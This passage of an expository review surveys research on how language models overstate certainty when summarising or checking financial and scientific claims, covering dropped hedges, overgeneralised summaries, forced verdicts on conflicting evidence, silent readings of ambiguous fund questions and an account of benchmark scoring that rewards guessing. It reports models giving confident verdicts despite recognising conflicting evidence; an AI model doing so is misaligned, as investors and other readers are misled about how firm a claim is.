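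Models also strengthen claims when they reword text without shortening it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to reword single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and another model to judge whether each new version sounded more or less certain. In plain paraphrases of scientific findings, certainty changed in 37.5% to 64% of cases. Across all tasks, most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one case, a radiologist had named a lung disease as one possible explanation for something on an X-ray, and the paraphrase gave it as the cause. Differences in length did not fully explain the effect.

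The 129 people who rated how certain a sample of sentences sounded agreed only weakly with one another. The judging model matched their average rating better than a typical rater did, which makes the overall rates more believable than any single judgement.

The models changed the certainty of findings more often when they rewrote them as if for The New York Times, doing so in up to 75% of cases. Human writers changed it in 23.9% of their news reports of the same findings, although they had other aims and sometimes more information. Larger models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty in 55.7% of its news rewrites, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 did no better than the smallest model in its family.

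Belem and colleagues did not test financial text, but their results for radiology reports may be a closer guide to it than their results for research findings, because both radiology reports and financial text contain many hedges about one particular case. The models altered certainty in 12.5–38.3% of the radiology sentences, less often than in the research findings. The share of radiology sentences that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one paraphrase by Claude Haiku 4.5 to 40% after five. Company statements can also go through several rewrites, for example when a broker's app summarises a news story about an analyst's note.

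Models can also widen a claim's scope. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries turned findings about a specific group into general statements, put past results in the present tense or turned descriptions into recommendations. In one original, two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood-sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, with no dose or time limit. Similarly, a model can turn "Sales grew 9% in our German stores last quarter" into "the company's sales are growing".

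DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt, while the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. For 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts. Those experts were writing for other doctors, so the gap might be smaller if the models were compared with a company's press office. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so its ranking may no longer hold. A later Claude model was among the worst at preserving the original level of certainty in the news rewrites that Belem and colleagues tested.

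The two studies also found different effects when they tested remedies. Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Belem and colleagues asked models to preserve meaning and certainty and to add nothing, which reduced changes in certainty from 50.6% to 40.1% of paraphrases and removed the tilt towards overstatement. The least random setting of a model produced fewer broad conclusions in the first study but more changes in certainty in the second. The studies tested different models and measured different things, so a setting that keeps a claim narrow could still remove its "may".

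Summaries seem to keep some kinds of hedges better than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos lost conversational hedges, while formal hedges became slightly more frequent. If earnings calls follow the same pattern, a summary is more likely to drop an executive's "I guess" than "subject to regulatory approval".

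Readers without specialist training may be the least likely to infer a qualification that a summary leaves out. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees. Laypeople rated unqualified statements, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", as more broadly applicable and more credible than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave such statements even higher ratings.

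### When the model chooses its own words for risk

A summary can keep a hedge and still get its strength wrong. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models simulated forecasts of events such as floods, cancer and winning a bet. For each forecast, a model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the estimate was. Likelihood and certainty are separate because a 70% chance of approval could be estimated from hundreds of similar applications or from five.

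The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on how consistently it used stronger phrases for higher numbers. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood but only 0.37 on certainty, and no other model exceeded 0.40 on certainty. The models mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", however certain the estimate was. Giving them the underlying figures did not help, which suggests that they have trouble choosing the words rather than doing the arithmetic.

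The low scores depend partly on the method. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when the researchers instead measured uncertainty by the spread of each forecast. The models also had to use a fixed list of phrases, so they couldn't add explanations as they could in a real summary, and none of the forecasts came from a company. Still, a summary that replaces "we have data from only five patients" with "somewhat uncertain" omits the information an investor needs.

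### Compared with never opening the filing

Defenders of these tools could argue that many private investors would never have opened the filing, so even a summary without its caveats leaves them better informed. Lee and colleagues' results give this argument some support. More than two-thirds of the MD&A judgments survived a plain summary, as did three-quarters of those on earnings calls. The team also tested summaries in a commercial product that forecasts share returns for professional investors, and judged the forecasts by how well the predicted ranking of companies matched the actual ranking in the next quarter. Their relative figures imply that plain summaries kept about 87% of the full documents' forecasting signal in less than a tenth of the text.

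That is good news mainly for someone who invests in many companies at once, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. An investor choosing a single share has only one summary and cannot tell from it whether it is faithful. Some of the judgments that matched probably did so by luck, since a guess among three labels will sometimes match.

Whether a summary without caveats harms an investor depends largely on what they would have done without it. Someone who was going to buy the shares on a friend's tip is probably better off with 20 accurate facts. But the summary may leave an investor worse off if it gives them the confidence to buy the shares when they would otherwise have left the money in a diversified fund.

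The objection strongly supports offering summaries but only weakly supports leaving out the caveats. The prompt that kept caveats cost Lee and colleagues less than half a cent more per MD&A section than the plain prompt, and it cost no more for earnings calls. Marlow's app could have shown "Revenue up 12%, but only 4% without the acquisition" on one line.

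## How an open question gets a firm answer

A model sometimes gives a firm answer to a question that the available text does not settle. This can happen when a checker has to label a claim although the evidence is missing or mixed. It can also happen when a question or figure has several possible meanings and the model picks one without saying so. In either case, the answer may look well supported because the model need not invent anything.

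### Two labels or four

A checker chooses its verdict from a fixed set of labels, which may be directional ("supported" and "refuted") or non-directional ("not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence"). The claims below are about the two invented companies.

| Claim | What the company's report contains | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| "Marlow's revenue rose last quarter." | Revenue went from $50 million to $56 million | Supported |
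| "Halden has permission to sell its drug." | Halden has not applied for permission yet | Refuted |
| "Halden will file this year." | A belief that the data may support a filing, subject to talks | Not enough evidence |
| "Marlow is growing fast." | Total revenue grew 12%, but the existing business grew only 4% | Conflicting evidence |

A checker that can answer only "true" or "false" will get the last two claims wrong whichever it picks. A better model would not remove this error, because it comes from the checker's design. With four labels, a correct answer is available for every claim, so a model that still labels an open claim "true" or "false" has overcommitted.

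Adding only one non-directional label leaves much of the problem unsolved. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, claims with conflicting evidence and let it answer only "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information". The model chose "supports" or "refutes" for 84% of the claims, and a majority vote of three models did so for 89%. The models may have rarely chosen "not enough information" because it poorly describes a case with plenty of evidence on both sides.

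### Firm verdicts on mixed evidence

Xu's main experiment added the missing label, "conflicting". It used 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a public collection of real-world claims that human annotators had already labelled and matched with evidence. The annotators had labelled 150 of the 285 as conflicting and 35 as lacking evidence. Each model received the annotators' evidence along with the claim, so a failed search cannot explain a wrong verdict. The claims are about general subjects such as health and immigration, not company statements, so the results do not give an error rate for financial checking.

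A panel of three models voted on each claim, and four newer models each judged the claims alone. The table shows how often the panel and each newer model gave a directional verdict when the annotators had not.

| Checker | Claims with conflicting evidence | Claims without enough evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of three models | 18.7% | 17.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% |
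| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% |

The second column of percentages is based on only 35 claims, so the differences between models may be due to chance. It does show that models also overcommit when the evidence doesn't conflict.

One of the claims was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence contradicted this for healthy people but qualified that finding for people with lung disease who wear an N95 mask for a long time. The panel answered "refutes", with an average stated confidence of 0.96 out of 1. A reader with lung disease would not have learned about the qualification from this answer.

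The models made these errors even though Xu's prompt listed four situations that call for "conflicting", included an instruction not to reduce a mixed case to "refutes", and gave three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". With a neutral prompt that only named the four labels and described each in a few words, the four single models labelled between 59% and 64% of the conflicting claims as either supported or refuted. An app that gives its model only the four labels may therefore do worse than the table suggests.

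One of the prompt's four situations is a claim that is literally true but omits context that would change the impression it gives. Under that rule, "Marlow's revenue rose 12%" would also count as conflicting, so a checker that applied it could catch a caveat that a summary had dropped. A checker that only compares the number with the filing would mark the claim as supported.

However, the labels are open to dispute. The prompt also tells models to answer "conflicting" when one part of a claim is true and another is false. Many people would call such a claim false, and a model that does the same has not obviously made a mistake. Xu asked two people to label 20 of the claims independently from the same written rules. They agreed on only 10, and they never both labelled the same claim a genuine conflict. Xu did not complete the larger human review, and so presents every rate as disagreement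 with the dataset's labels, not as confirmed error. Some of the measured overcommitment is probably reasonable disagreement about what counts as a conflict.

In the same exercise, nine of the 20 claims were too vague to check. Four had no stated time period, and four used a word such as "secure" or "unfair" without a standard for it. The claim "Halden is a safe investment" has both problems.

Checkers also sometimes call evidence conflicting when it is one-sided. The panel did this on 17 of 100 such claims. Letting a single "conflicting" vote decide the outcome cut the panel's overcommitment on conflicting claims from 18.7% to 10.0%, but lowered its accuracy on the one-sided claims from 78% to 67%. A checker that never gave a firm verdict would avoid unjustified ones, but it would be useless to an investor who asks whether a dividend has been approved.

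### Recognising a conflict and ruling anyway

A model could overcommit because it reads poorly and misses that the evidence both supports and refutes the claim. Xu tested this by giving the same model each claim and its evidence again in a new conversation, without the earlier verdict or any labels. Xu asked only whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and required the model to quote a passage for each.

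GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had earlier chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. Both rarely reported a conflict where there was none, doing so for only 7.5% and 11.6% of the claims on which they had correctly given a directional verdict. Poor reading therefore does not explain about two thirds of these two models' errors. The other two models often failed to report a conflict even for claims they had labelled conflicting, so Xu drew no conclusion about them.

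Asking directly about conflict draws attention to it, so this result doesn't prove that the models considered the conflict when they gave their verdicts. Xu came closer to showing this with a further test, in which each model listed the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it. In 18 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 27 remaining errors and 23 of Claude Sonnet 5's 33, the model had listed evidence against the side it then chose.

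Making the list reduced overcommitment in three of the four models, although most of it remained. GPT-5.6 Terra improved partly because it used the "conflicting" label more readily overall, and its share of false "conflicting" verdicts on one-sided claims rose from 9% to 20%.

Xu points out that missing evidence and conflicting evidence need different fixes. A better search may find missing evidence, but it cannot help a model that already has evidence for both sides. With company forecasts, the missing evidence may not exist yet. Whether Halden files this year depends on talks that have not taken place, so no search can find the answer. A checker that keeps searching may only collect more articles that repeat the claim.

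### What overcommitment does to a thousand verdicts

Even a moderate rate of overcommitment can affect a noticeable share of the verdicts people see. Suppose that users send a checker 1,000 claims about companies, that 300 of these are open, and that the checker gives every one of the other 700 a correct directional verdict. At an overcommitment rate of 30%, which is close to the results for GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, another 90 claims receive a direction that they should not have. The checker has then issued 790 directional verdicts:

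90 ÷ (700 + 90) ≈ 11%

About one in nine of its firm answers has no sufficient basis. The share depends heavily on both assumptions.

| Open claims per 1,000 | Overcommitment rate | Unjustified directional verdicts | Share of all directional verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 30 | 3% |
| 300 | 30% | 90 | 11% |
| 300 | 60% | 180 | 20% |
| 300 | 100% (only "true" and "false" available) | 300 | 30% |

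These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Neither Xu nor Wack and Warren, who studied Grok's public fact-checks, measured what share of the claims investors check is open. The share could be high, because much of what people say about a company concerns its future.

A single accuracy score would hide the problem. In the 30% case with 300 open claims, the checker labels 910 of the 1,000 claims correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 91% accuracy. Users who act only on firm verdicts would face an error rate of 11% rather than 9%, with nothing to show them which verdicts were wrong.

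### A forced choice between two companies

Asking which share to buy can force an answer in one direction, as a two-label checker does. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) showed 36 statements about two unnamed companies to nine models and 99 people. The statements resembled lines from the financial press, such as that sales remained strong or that higher costs would hurt margins. One company had 16 good statements and 8 bad ones, and the other had 8 good and 4 bad. The ratio of good to bad was two to one for both companies, and the participants had to say which company's shares they would buy.

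If only the ratio mattered, each company would be chosen about half the time. The models picked the company with fewer statements 31% of the time on average, and people picked it 40% of the time. Individual models ranged from 6% for GPT-3.5 to 66% for Gemma 2 9B. GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI model in the test, picked it 43% of the time, and chance could explain that difference from half.

Mai and colleagues interpret the average as an illusory pattern, in which a model associates good news with the company it has read more about. Their follow-up gives this some support, because three of the four models they retested still preferred the larger company when its record was slightly worse than the smaller one's, with 14 good statements to 8 bad. But 16 good statements out of 24 are somewhat stronger evidence of a sound company than 8 out of 12, so a cautious investor could have reason to choose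 the company with more coverage.

The design of the question matters more here than the cause of the preference. The researchers told participants that they must answer and discarded replies that did not make a clear choice, so the results could not include "These statements favour neither company", which is arguably the best answer. A user who asks an assistant to pick one of two shares imposes the same restriction. If the average preference carries over, the assistant would tend to choose larger companies over small ones, which get less coverage.

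In another task, about causes, models and people read that the owners of three local construction companies had recently stayed at the same guest house, and that all three companies later raised their prices sharply. They rated how far the visits might be connected with the resulting profits, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a great deal), with 4 meaning uncertain. Across this story and a similar one about a missed promotion, the models' average rating was 5.37 and the people's was 4.34. When the researchers changed the order of events to rule against a connection, four of the models gave ratings of around 2.6, so they did respond to evidence, but they leaned towards a cause when the evidence was ambiguous. A finance app that explains why a share price moved has to make the same kind of judgment, often from little more than two events on the same day.

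### One question with five correct answers

A question can also be open because the user has left something out. "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" has several correct answers, although it sounds like a request for one number. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, calculated five that were correct for this Indian mutual fund on 30 September 2026.

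| What the investor holds | Period | Return per year |
|---|---|---|
| Regular plan, gains left in the fund | 3 years | 13.97% |
| Direct plan, gains left in the fund | 3 years | 14.72% |
| Regular plan, with cash payouts | 3 years | 15.12% |
| Direct plan, 5,000 rupees invested every month | 5 years | 13.66% |
| Direct plan, one lump sum | 5 years | 15.67% |

The Regular and Direct plans hold the same shares. Investors buy the Regular plan through a distributor, whose commission comes out of the fund, so that plan's return is lower. On 1 million rupees invested, the difference over three years is about 29,300 rupees. The highest three-year figure can also mislead. An investor who took cash payouts ended up with 144.1 rupees for every 100 invested, compared with 147.9 for someone who left the gains in the same plan. The payout investor's percentage return is still higher because the calculation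 accounts for when each payment arrived.

Yadav and colleagues use the term frame collapse for an answer that commits to one interpretation of an incomplete question without establishing or stating it. One form is a silent reading. If the assistant replies "14.72% a year" to somebody who holds the Regular plan, the number is real and the arithmetic is right, but the figure is for a different plan. Another form is mislabelling, in which the model gives a figure the name the user asked for although the figure measures something else.

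Many questions about company reports can be read in more than one way. "How fast did Marlow grow?" has at least two correct answers, and "When does Halden's second half begin?" may also have two. An assistant that answers either question with a single figure or date has chosen one reading for the investor without saying so.

### When a model gets one vaguely named figure

Indian funds suit this research because their plans and tax rules have formal definitions, so researchers can compute the right answer for each interpretation. In their first experiment, Yadav and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B questions about fund data. A lookup tool returned either a single record with a vague field name or a set of records with clear labels. In 14 of the questions, the single record did not contain the figure the user had asked for.

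Each model answered those 14 questions in three wordings, giving 126 answers for each type of record. Seven were wrong with the labelled records, compared with 96 (76%) with the single vague record. In the wider set of questions with a single record, only one of the 162 answers included a question to the user.

In one case, the user asked for the net inflow into equity funds, the money that investors put in minus what they took out. The tool returned a field called "growth" with the value 84,955. That was the month's change in the funds' total assets in crore (units of 10 million rupees), including the effect of rising share prices. GPT-4.1 reported it as the net inflow, but the real inflow was 29,329 crore, so its answer was 2.9 times the correct figure.

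An error of this kind can reverse a conclusion. Another question was whether funds that invest in large companies had beaten the Nifty 50, an index of 50 large Indian companies. All nine answers wrongly said that they had. The funds had returned 8.2%, and the tool gave 7.6% for the index, but that figure counted only the change in share prices. With dividends included, as India's regulator requires for such comparisons, the index had returned 8.9%.

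The comparison between 96 and 7 errors overstates what better labels alone could do, because the labelled records also contained the correct figure. To separate the two effects, the researchers gave three small models the single record again with accurate field names. When the record was about a different company, fund or plan, mislabelled answers fell from 42 to 10 out of 54. When it measured something close to what the user wanted, such as a change in assets instead of an inflow, they fell only from 59 to 57 out of 72. In those cases, the user's wording seems to have influenced the answers more than the correct label did.

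Newer models do not all share this weakness. GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong in 38 of 126 answers and flagged the gap or asked a question in the other 88. Gemini 3.8 Flash, also recent, was wrong in 99, and the three small models were wrong in 106 to 113. An investor who switches between up-to-date assistants could therefore find that they handle the same vague question quite differently.

An assistant can also ask too often. A prompt that made a small model compare the data with the question before answering cut its wrong answers from 38 to 9 out of 53. However, the model asked the user something in 33 cases, up from 1, and its plainly correct answers fell from 11 to none. Even when the data had clear labels and no question was needed, the model still asked a question in 21 of 53 cases. Users who get a question back every time may stop using a careful assistant.

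Yadav and colleagues stress that the study shows how these failures arise, not how often they occur. They wrote the questions and deliberately supplied records that did not fit, so the 76% is not an error rate for real finance apps. Another AI model judged most of the answers, although a person with financial training who reviewed 50 of them largely agreed with its judgments.

### What fills the gap

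When the data doesn't settle a question, small details of how it is presented can determine the answer. In the second experiment, researchers gave 11 current models a table with the returns of both the Direct and the Regular plan. Most of the models gave both figures and named the plan for each, which is the right response when the user has not said which plan they own. But in 130 of the 145 answers that showed both, the model put the plan from the table's first column first. When the researchers swapped the columns, the plan listed first changed in 61 of 84 pairs of answers. They did not test whether readers act on the first number they see.

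Sometimes a model assumed the missing fact. Users in this experiment wrote that they had "been investing since 2021", which suggests repeated payments. Two separate AI readers agreed on 81 of the answers that chose between monthly payments and a lump sum without saying so, and all 81 had assumed a lump sum.

In the final experiment, models could look up an investor's profile and were asked how much a sale of fund units would pay. One investor lived outside India, so the fund would withhold tax before paying out. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1, which the researchers had chosen because they failed in earlier trials, often missed this and overstated the payment by 16,484 rupees (about $190). GPT-4.1 also relied on a tax rule that India had replaced in July 2024. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked up the missing fact without a reminder and were right in all 20 runs, though these covered only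 two cases.

Gemini 3.8 Flash handled the investor's tax status perfectly but the vague field name badly. The experiments differ in format and scoring, so they can't be compared exactly, but they suggest that how carefully an assistant handles one kind of missing information is a poor guide to how carefully it handles another.

### A judge that accepts silent readings

Companies that build assistants often use a second model to judge the answers. Yadav and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol judge the 162 answers that the three older models had given from a single record. A silent reading agrees with its data, so checking only for that agreement would not reveal a problem.

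Without knowing what the user had meant, the judge identified 40 of 44 answers with mislabelled figures when it had a data dictionary (a short description of what each field measures), compared with 23 when it saw the data alone. But it passed 42 of the 52 answers that chose one reading of a vague question without saying so. It also rejected 17 of 61 acceptable answers.

The judge's leniency is understandable, because an assistant that gives a correct return when asked for "the return" has answered the question as the user put it. The answer lacks only a statement such as "this is for the Direct plan". A judge could check for such a statement if its instructions required one, or if it had a separate correct answer for each interpretation. The researchers did not test either approach.

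### Whether the tone warns the reader

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's guess sounds like a guess. They used 142 factual questions and five models whose weights anyone can download. They asked each question once in full and once without the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The right response to a shortened question is usually to ask who or what it refers to.

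The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer for 33.7% of the shortened questions, and answered the rest. Their error rate on the questions they answered rose from 39.1% for the full versions to 52.0% for the shortened ones. The models stated which person or thing they had assumed, or mentioned that something was missing, in only 27 of their 471 answers to shortened questions (5.7%). From the other 444 answers, the user could not tell which person or thing the model had assumed.

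The wording gave little warning that an answer was wrong. Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge from the model, such as "I think" or "might". Wrong answers contained a hedge 27.3% of the time when the question was incomplete and 22.3% when it was complete, a difference that chance could explain.

Hedges carried some information, since answers with one were wrong 64.0% of the time and answers without one 40.2%. But a reader who distrusted every hedged answer and trusted all the others would still have accepted many errors. Sadi and colleagues gave the wording a score of 0.56 for how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

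Two features of the study may have raised the 75.3%. The prompt told the models to be accurate and concise, which could discourage caution. The scoring also treated milder words such as "likely" and "generally" the same as plain statements, so "no hedge" includes some answers that were not entirely firm. The typical wrong answer was an ordinary sentence in a neutral tone, and only 2.1% of the wrong answers used emphatic wording such as "definitely".

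The questions covered general knowledge, geography, medicine and a little law, but not finance, and the test included none of the leading commercial models. The finding still matters for investors because financial summaries are also normally written in a neutral tone. "The fund returned 14.72% a year" reads the same whether the assistant has confirmed the investor's plan or assumed it.

### Why a model might guess

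One proposed explanation is that developers reward models for guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students facing hard exam questions. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, a student loses nothing by guessing. Most popular tests that developers use to compare models are scored this way, and developers tend to choose training methods that raise the scores.

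The incentive changes if wrong answers cost points. Let *p* be the chance that a guess is right and *L* the penalty for a wrong answer, with no points for declining to answer:

Expected score from guessing = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

A guess has an expected score above zero only when *p*, the chance of being right, is greater than *L* ÷ (1 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. Without a penalty, the model should guess even if it has only a 5% chance of being right. With a penalty of one point, it should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of three points, only if it is more than 75% likely.

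A later version of the work shows how ordinary scoring can discourage a safer model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had GPT-5 answer 4,326 short factual questions. They then added a safeguard that let the model answer only if two separate attempts agreed. This cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of all questions, but also cut correct answers from 49% to 42%. A developer looking only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. The researchers propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question, so that a model can adjust how cautiously it answers. When they did this, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models they tested.

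People who grade answers can create the same incentive by accident. The two raters in *Wrong with Confidence* agreed closely, yet both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. Sadi and colleagues noticed this only in a later audit, when they reclassified 247 replies that asked for information or declined to answer. Training a model on the original marks would have penalised it for asking questions such as "which team do you mean?"

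This account fits the evidence on overcommitment, but none of the studies of open questions tested it. Xu mentions it as a possible reason why models underuse both non-directional labels, and adds that outsiders cannot observe the training incentives. It also doesn't fit Xu's experiment neatly, because a four-label test gives full marks for a correct "conflicting" and a model gains nothing by avoiding that label. The incentive could explain the result only if models had learned a general habit of choosing a side in earlier training and carried it over to the test.

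The theory explains less about tone. Kalai and colleagues sort answers into correct, incorrect and declined, and leave phrases such as "I would guess" for later work. Their account therefore predicts that a model will guess but not that it will omit the words that mark a guess. It also does not explain why a model would attach the user's label to the wrong figure. Yadav and colleagues suggest, more simply, that a model may reasonably treat a tool's output as what the user asked for.

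A direct test of whether scoring causes models to overcommit would train two models that differ only in whether wrong answers are penalised, then compare their verdicts on claims such as "Halden will file this year". The experiment with GPT-5 changed only the instructions and scoring for an already trained model, so it shows that penalties change which model looks best, but not that past scoring caused today's models to overcommit.

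## Misreading a true statement and missing a false one

Even when a statement is clearly true or clearly false, a model can fail an investor in two ways. It can misread the statement, giving a false account of what the statement says. It can also report a false statement accurately and so pass on misinformation, meaning a false or misleading claim already in the text. A tool that prevents one of these failures may have no effect on the other, or may even make it worse.

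Suppose Marlow Pumps tells investors, "We expect revenue to grow about 10% next year, provided no large customer cancels." Someone also circulates a forged press release in which Marlow raises its forecast to 30%. A forecast counts as true here if the company really holds it.

| | The model reports the source faithfully | The model misreads the source |
|---|---|---|
| The source is true (Marlow's own forecast) | "Marlow expects growth of about 10% if no large customer cancels." The investor knows what Marlow said. | "Marlow will grow 10% next year." The investor relies on a promise that Marlow never made. |
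| The source is false (the forged release) | "Marlow has raised its growth forecast to 30%." The investor gets the forger's message intact. | "Marlow's revenue has risen 30%." The investor gets a new error on top of the forgery. |

A faithful summary of the forged release matches the release, so comparing the two cannot expose the forgery. As with Facebook's risk warning, only other evidence can do that, such as Marlow's filings.

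Checkers can also make both errors. A checker might mark Marlow's real forecast "false" because the growth has not happened yet, even though the forecast was honest, or it might mark the forged release "true".

### What a stricter detector costs

Every detector has a threshold for how suspicious a text must look before the detector flags it, even if only the wording of a prompt sets that threshold. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that 50 of 1,000 company statements are false. At a strict setting, a detector catches 45 of the 50 but also flags 20% of the 950 true statements, or 190, so 81% of its 235 warnings are wrong. A laxer setting might flag only 2% of the true statements, or 19, but catch only 30 of the false ones. False alarms can outnumber correct warnings whenever true statements greatly outnumber false ones.

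The 190 honest statements are unlikely to be a random selection. A detector that has only the text must rely on clues such as vague wording, a missing figure or a claim that nobody can verify yet, and honest hedged statements often have all of these. For example, "We believe the data may support a filing" contains no number and concerns the future. A forger can avoid these clues by writing a specific false claim, such as "revenue rose 28% to $64 million".

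### One paragraph with nothing to compare

*All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can detect false financial news from the text alone. Its benchmark, RFC-BENCH, contains 1,826 pairs of short news paragraphs about shares on the American market. Each pair consists of a paragraph from Yahoo Finance and a version that GPT-4.1 rewrote with a small change of meaning. Financial experts reviewed the rewrites. The examples below are based on those in the paper.

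| Alteration | Pairs | Real version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction reversed | 532 | A share rose 5% | It fell 5% |
| Number changed | 703 | Revenue grew 8% | Revenue grew 28% |
| Tone amplified | 253 | A policy may squeeze margins and could lead to losses | The policy puts the company at risk of a bankruptcy crisis |
| Cause replaced | 338 | New tariffs reduced profits | Dearer raw materials reduced profits |

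Jiang and colleagues cite turning a possibility into a certainty as an example of a small but harmful edit. None of the four kinds of edit in their benchmark isolates that change, so the benchmark does not measure how often models miss a deleted "may". Amplified tone comes closest, but it was also the hardest kind to define. Two annotators agreed on whether a rewrite had followed the rules in 84.6% of those cases, compared with 96–98% for the other kinds.

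In the main test, each model was given one paragraph, either real or altered, and had to answer "true" or "false". Guessing would be right about half the time. The best of the 14 models, DeepSeek-reasoner, was right 53.6% of the time, and GPT-5.2 was right 45.7% of the time. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt helped some models, but none reached 60%.

When models saw the original and altered versions side by side, the stronger ones scored between 85% and 97%. However, every pair contained an altered paragraph, so the models no longer had to decide whether a paragraph was false, only which of the four alterations it contained. The result shows that models are good at recognising a change when they have the original, but not that having it would raise their accuracy at judging truth from 54% to 97%.

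Jiang and colleagues interpret the low scores as a tendency to accept whatever sounds plausible, but their examples include errors in both directions. Models accepted a story about McDonald's earnings that had invented figures but read like a Reuters report. They also often rejected forward-looking or speculative statements, including a report projecting that Tesla's earnings would drop by nearly 30% in 2025, so an honest company risks having its statements about the future wrongly flagged as false.

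For many of the paragraphs, a score near 50% may be the best anyone could achieve. In one real headline, the hotel company Hilton Worldwide was up 11.2% since its last earnings report, and the altered version changed the figure to 0.6%. Both figures are plausible, so a reader who cannot look up the share price cannot tell which is real. Because the models were allowed only two labels, they had to commit to one even when they lacked the evidence to choose.

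### How trained systems reached 96%

By April 2026 some systems were getting nearly all of these paragraphs right. *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task* (Hoang and Nguyen, 2026) describes a competition's winning entry, which scored 95.4% and 96.3% on the two official test sets. The entry used a fine-tuned model, which is an existing model trained further on labelled examples of the task. Two other teams also scored above 95%, while GPT-4.1 with two examples in its prompt scored 55% and 57%.

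The competition, at ICWSM, an academic conference on the web and social media, took its data from the same collection, RFC-BENCH. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MFMDQwen*, got a similar result with a multilingual model trained on 1,805 RFC-BENCH paragraphs and tested on another 1,652. It judged 95.4% of the test paragraphs correctly. In both projects, the training and test paragraphs came from the same news site, and the same model rewrote paragraphs to make them false in the same four ways.

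The scores therefore show that the systems learned to sort this collection, but not how. Every false paragraph had passed through GPT-4.1 and no true one had, so a system could score well by recognising GPT-4.1's style. The results for small models fit that explanation. In Hoang and Nguyen's own tests, a model with only 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 53% before fine-tuning and 96% after.

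A rough calculation also suggests that the systems used more than signs of falsehood. Changed numbers account for 38.5% of the pairs. Suppose that such changes leave no clue in the text, as in the Hilton headline, and that a detector guesses on those pairs but judges all the others perfectly. Its expected accuracy is:

0.385 × 50% + 0.615 × 100% ≈ 81%

Some changed numbers will be inconsistent with another figure in the same paragraph, so the true ceiling is probably higher than 81%. The calculation also assumes that the test sets had the same mix of alterations as the whole collection. Even so, 96% is hard to explain without some other source of information.

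Memorisation is one possible explanation for the high overall score. Hoang and Nguyen divided the paragraphs at random, so a model could train on the real version of a story and then be tested on the altered one. A model that has learned that Hilton rose 11.2% can reject a version that says 0.6%. The final system's errors support this explanation, because the falsehoods it missed were concentrated in stories of which it had seen neither version. Hoang and Nguyen deny that this shows reliance on memorised text and argue that a changed number leaves hardly any linguistic clue. But that would make the high overall score harder to explain.

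None of the three teams reports a test that separates these explanations. Jiang and colleagues checked whether superficial features such as length, punctuation and shared words could explain the models' success, but only for the paired task. A direct test would have GPT-4.1 reword true paragraphs without changing their meaning and have people write the false ones. If the fine-tuned systems then rejected the reworded true paragraphs, they would be detecting machine rewriting. Such a detector would mislead someone whose app supplies machine-written summaries, because it would flag faithful summaries and pass false statements written by people.

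The skill also does not seem to carry over to checking claims against filings. MFMDQwen scored 70% on FinDVer, a test that gives the model a claim and paragraphs from a company's report, even though its training had included 554 such examples. Without that training, Qwen3-8B, the general model it was built on, scored 75%, and 81% when it reasoned before answering. With only 140 test items, the gap between 70% and 75% could be due to chance.

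### When the prompt describes the investor

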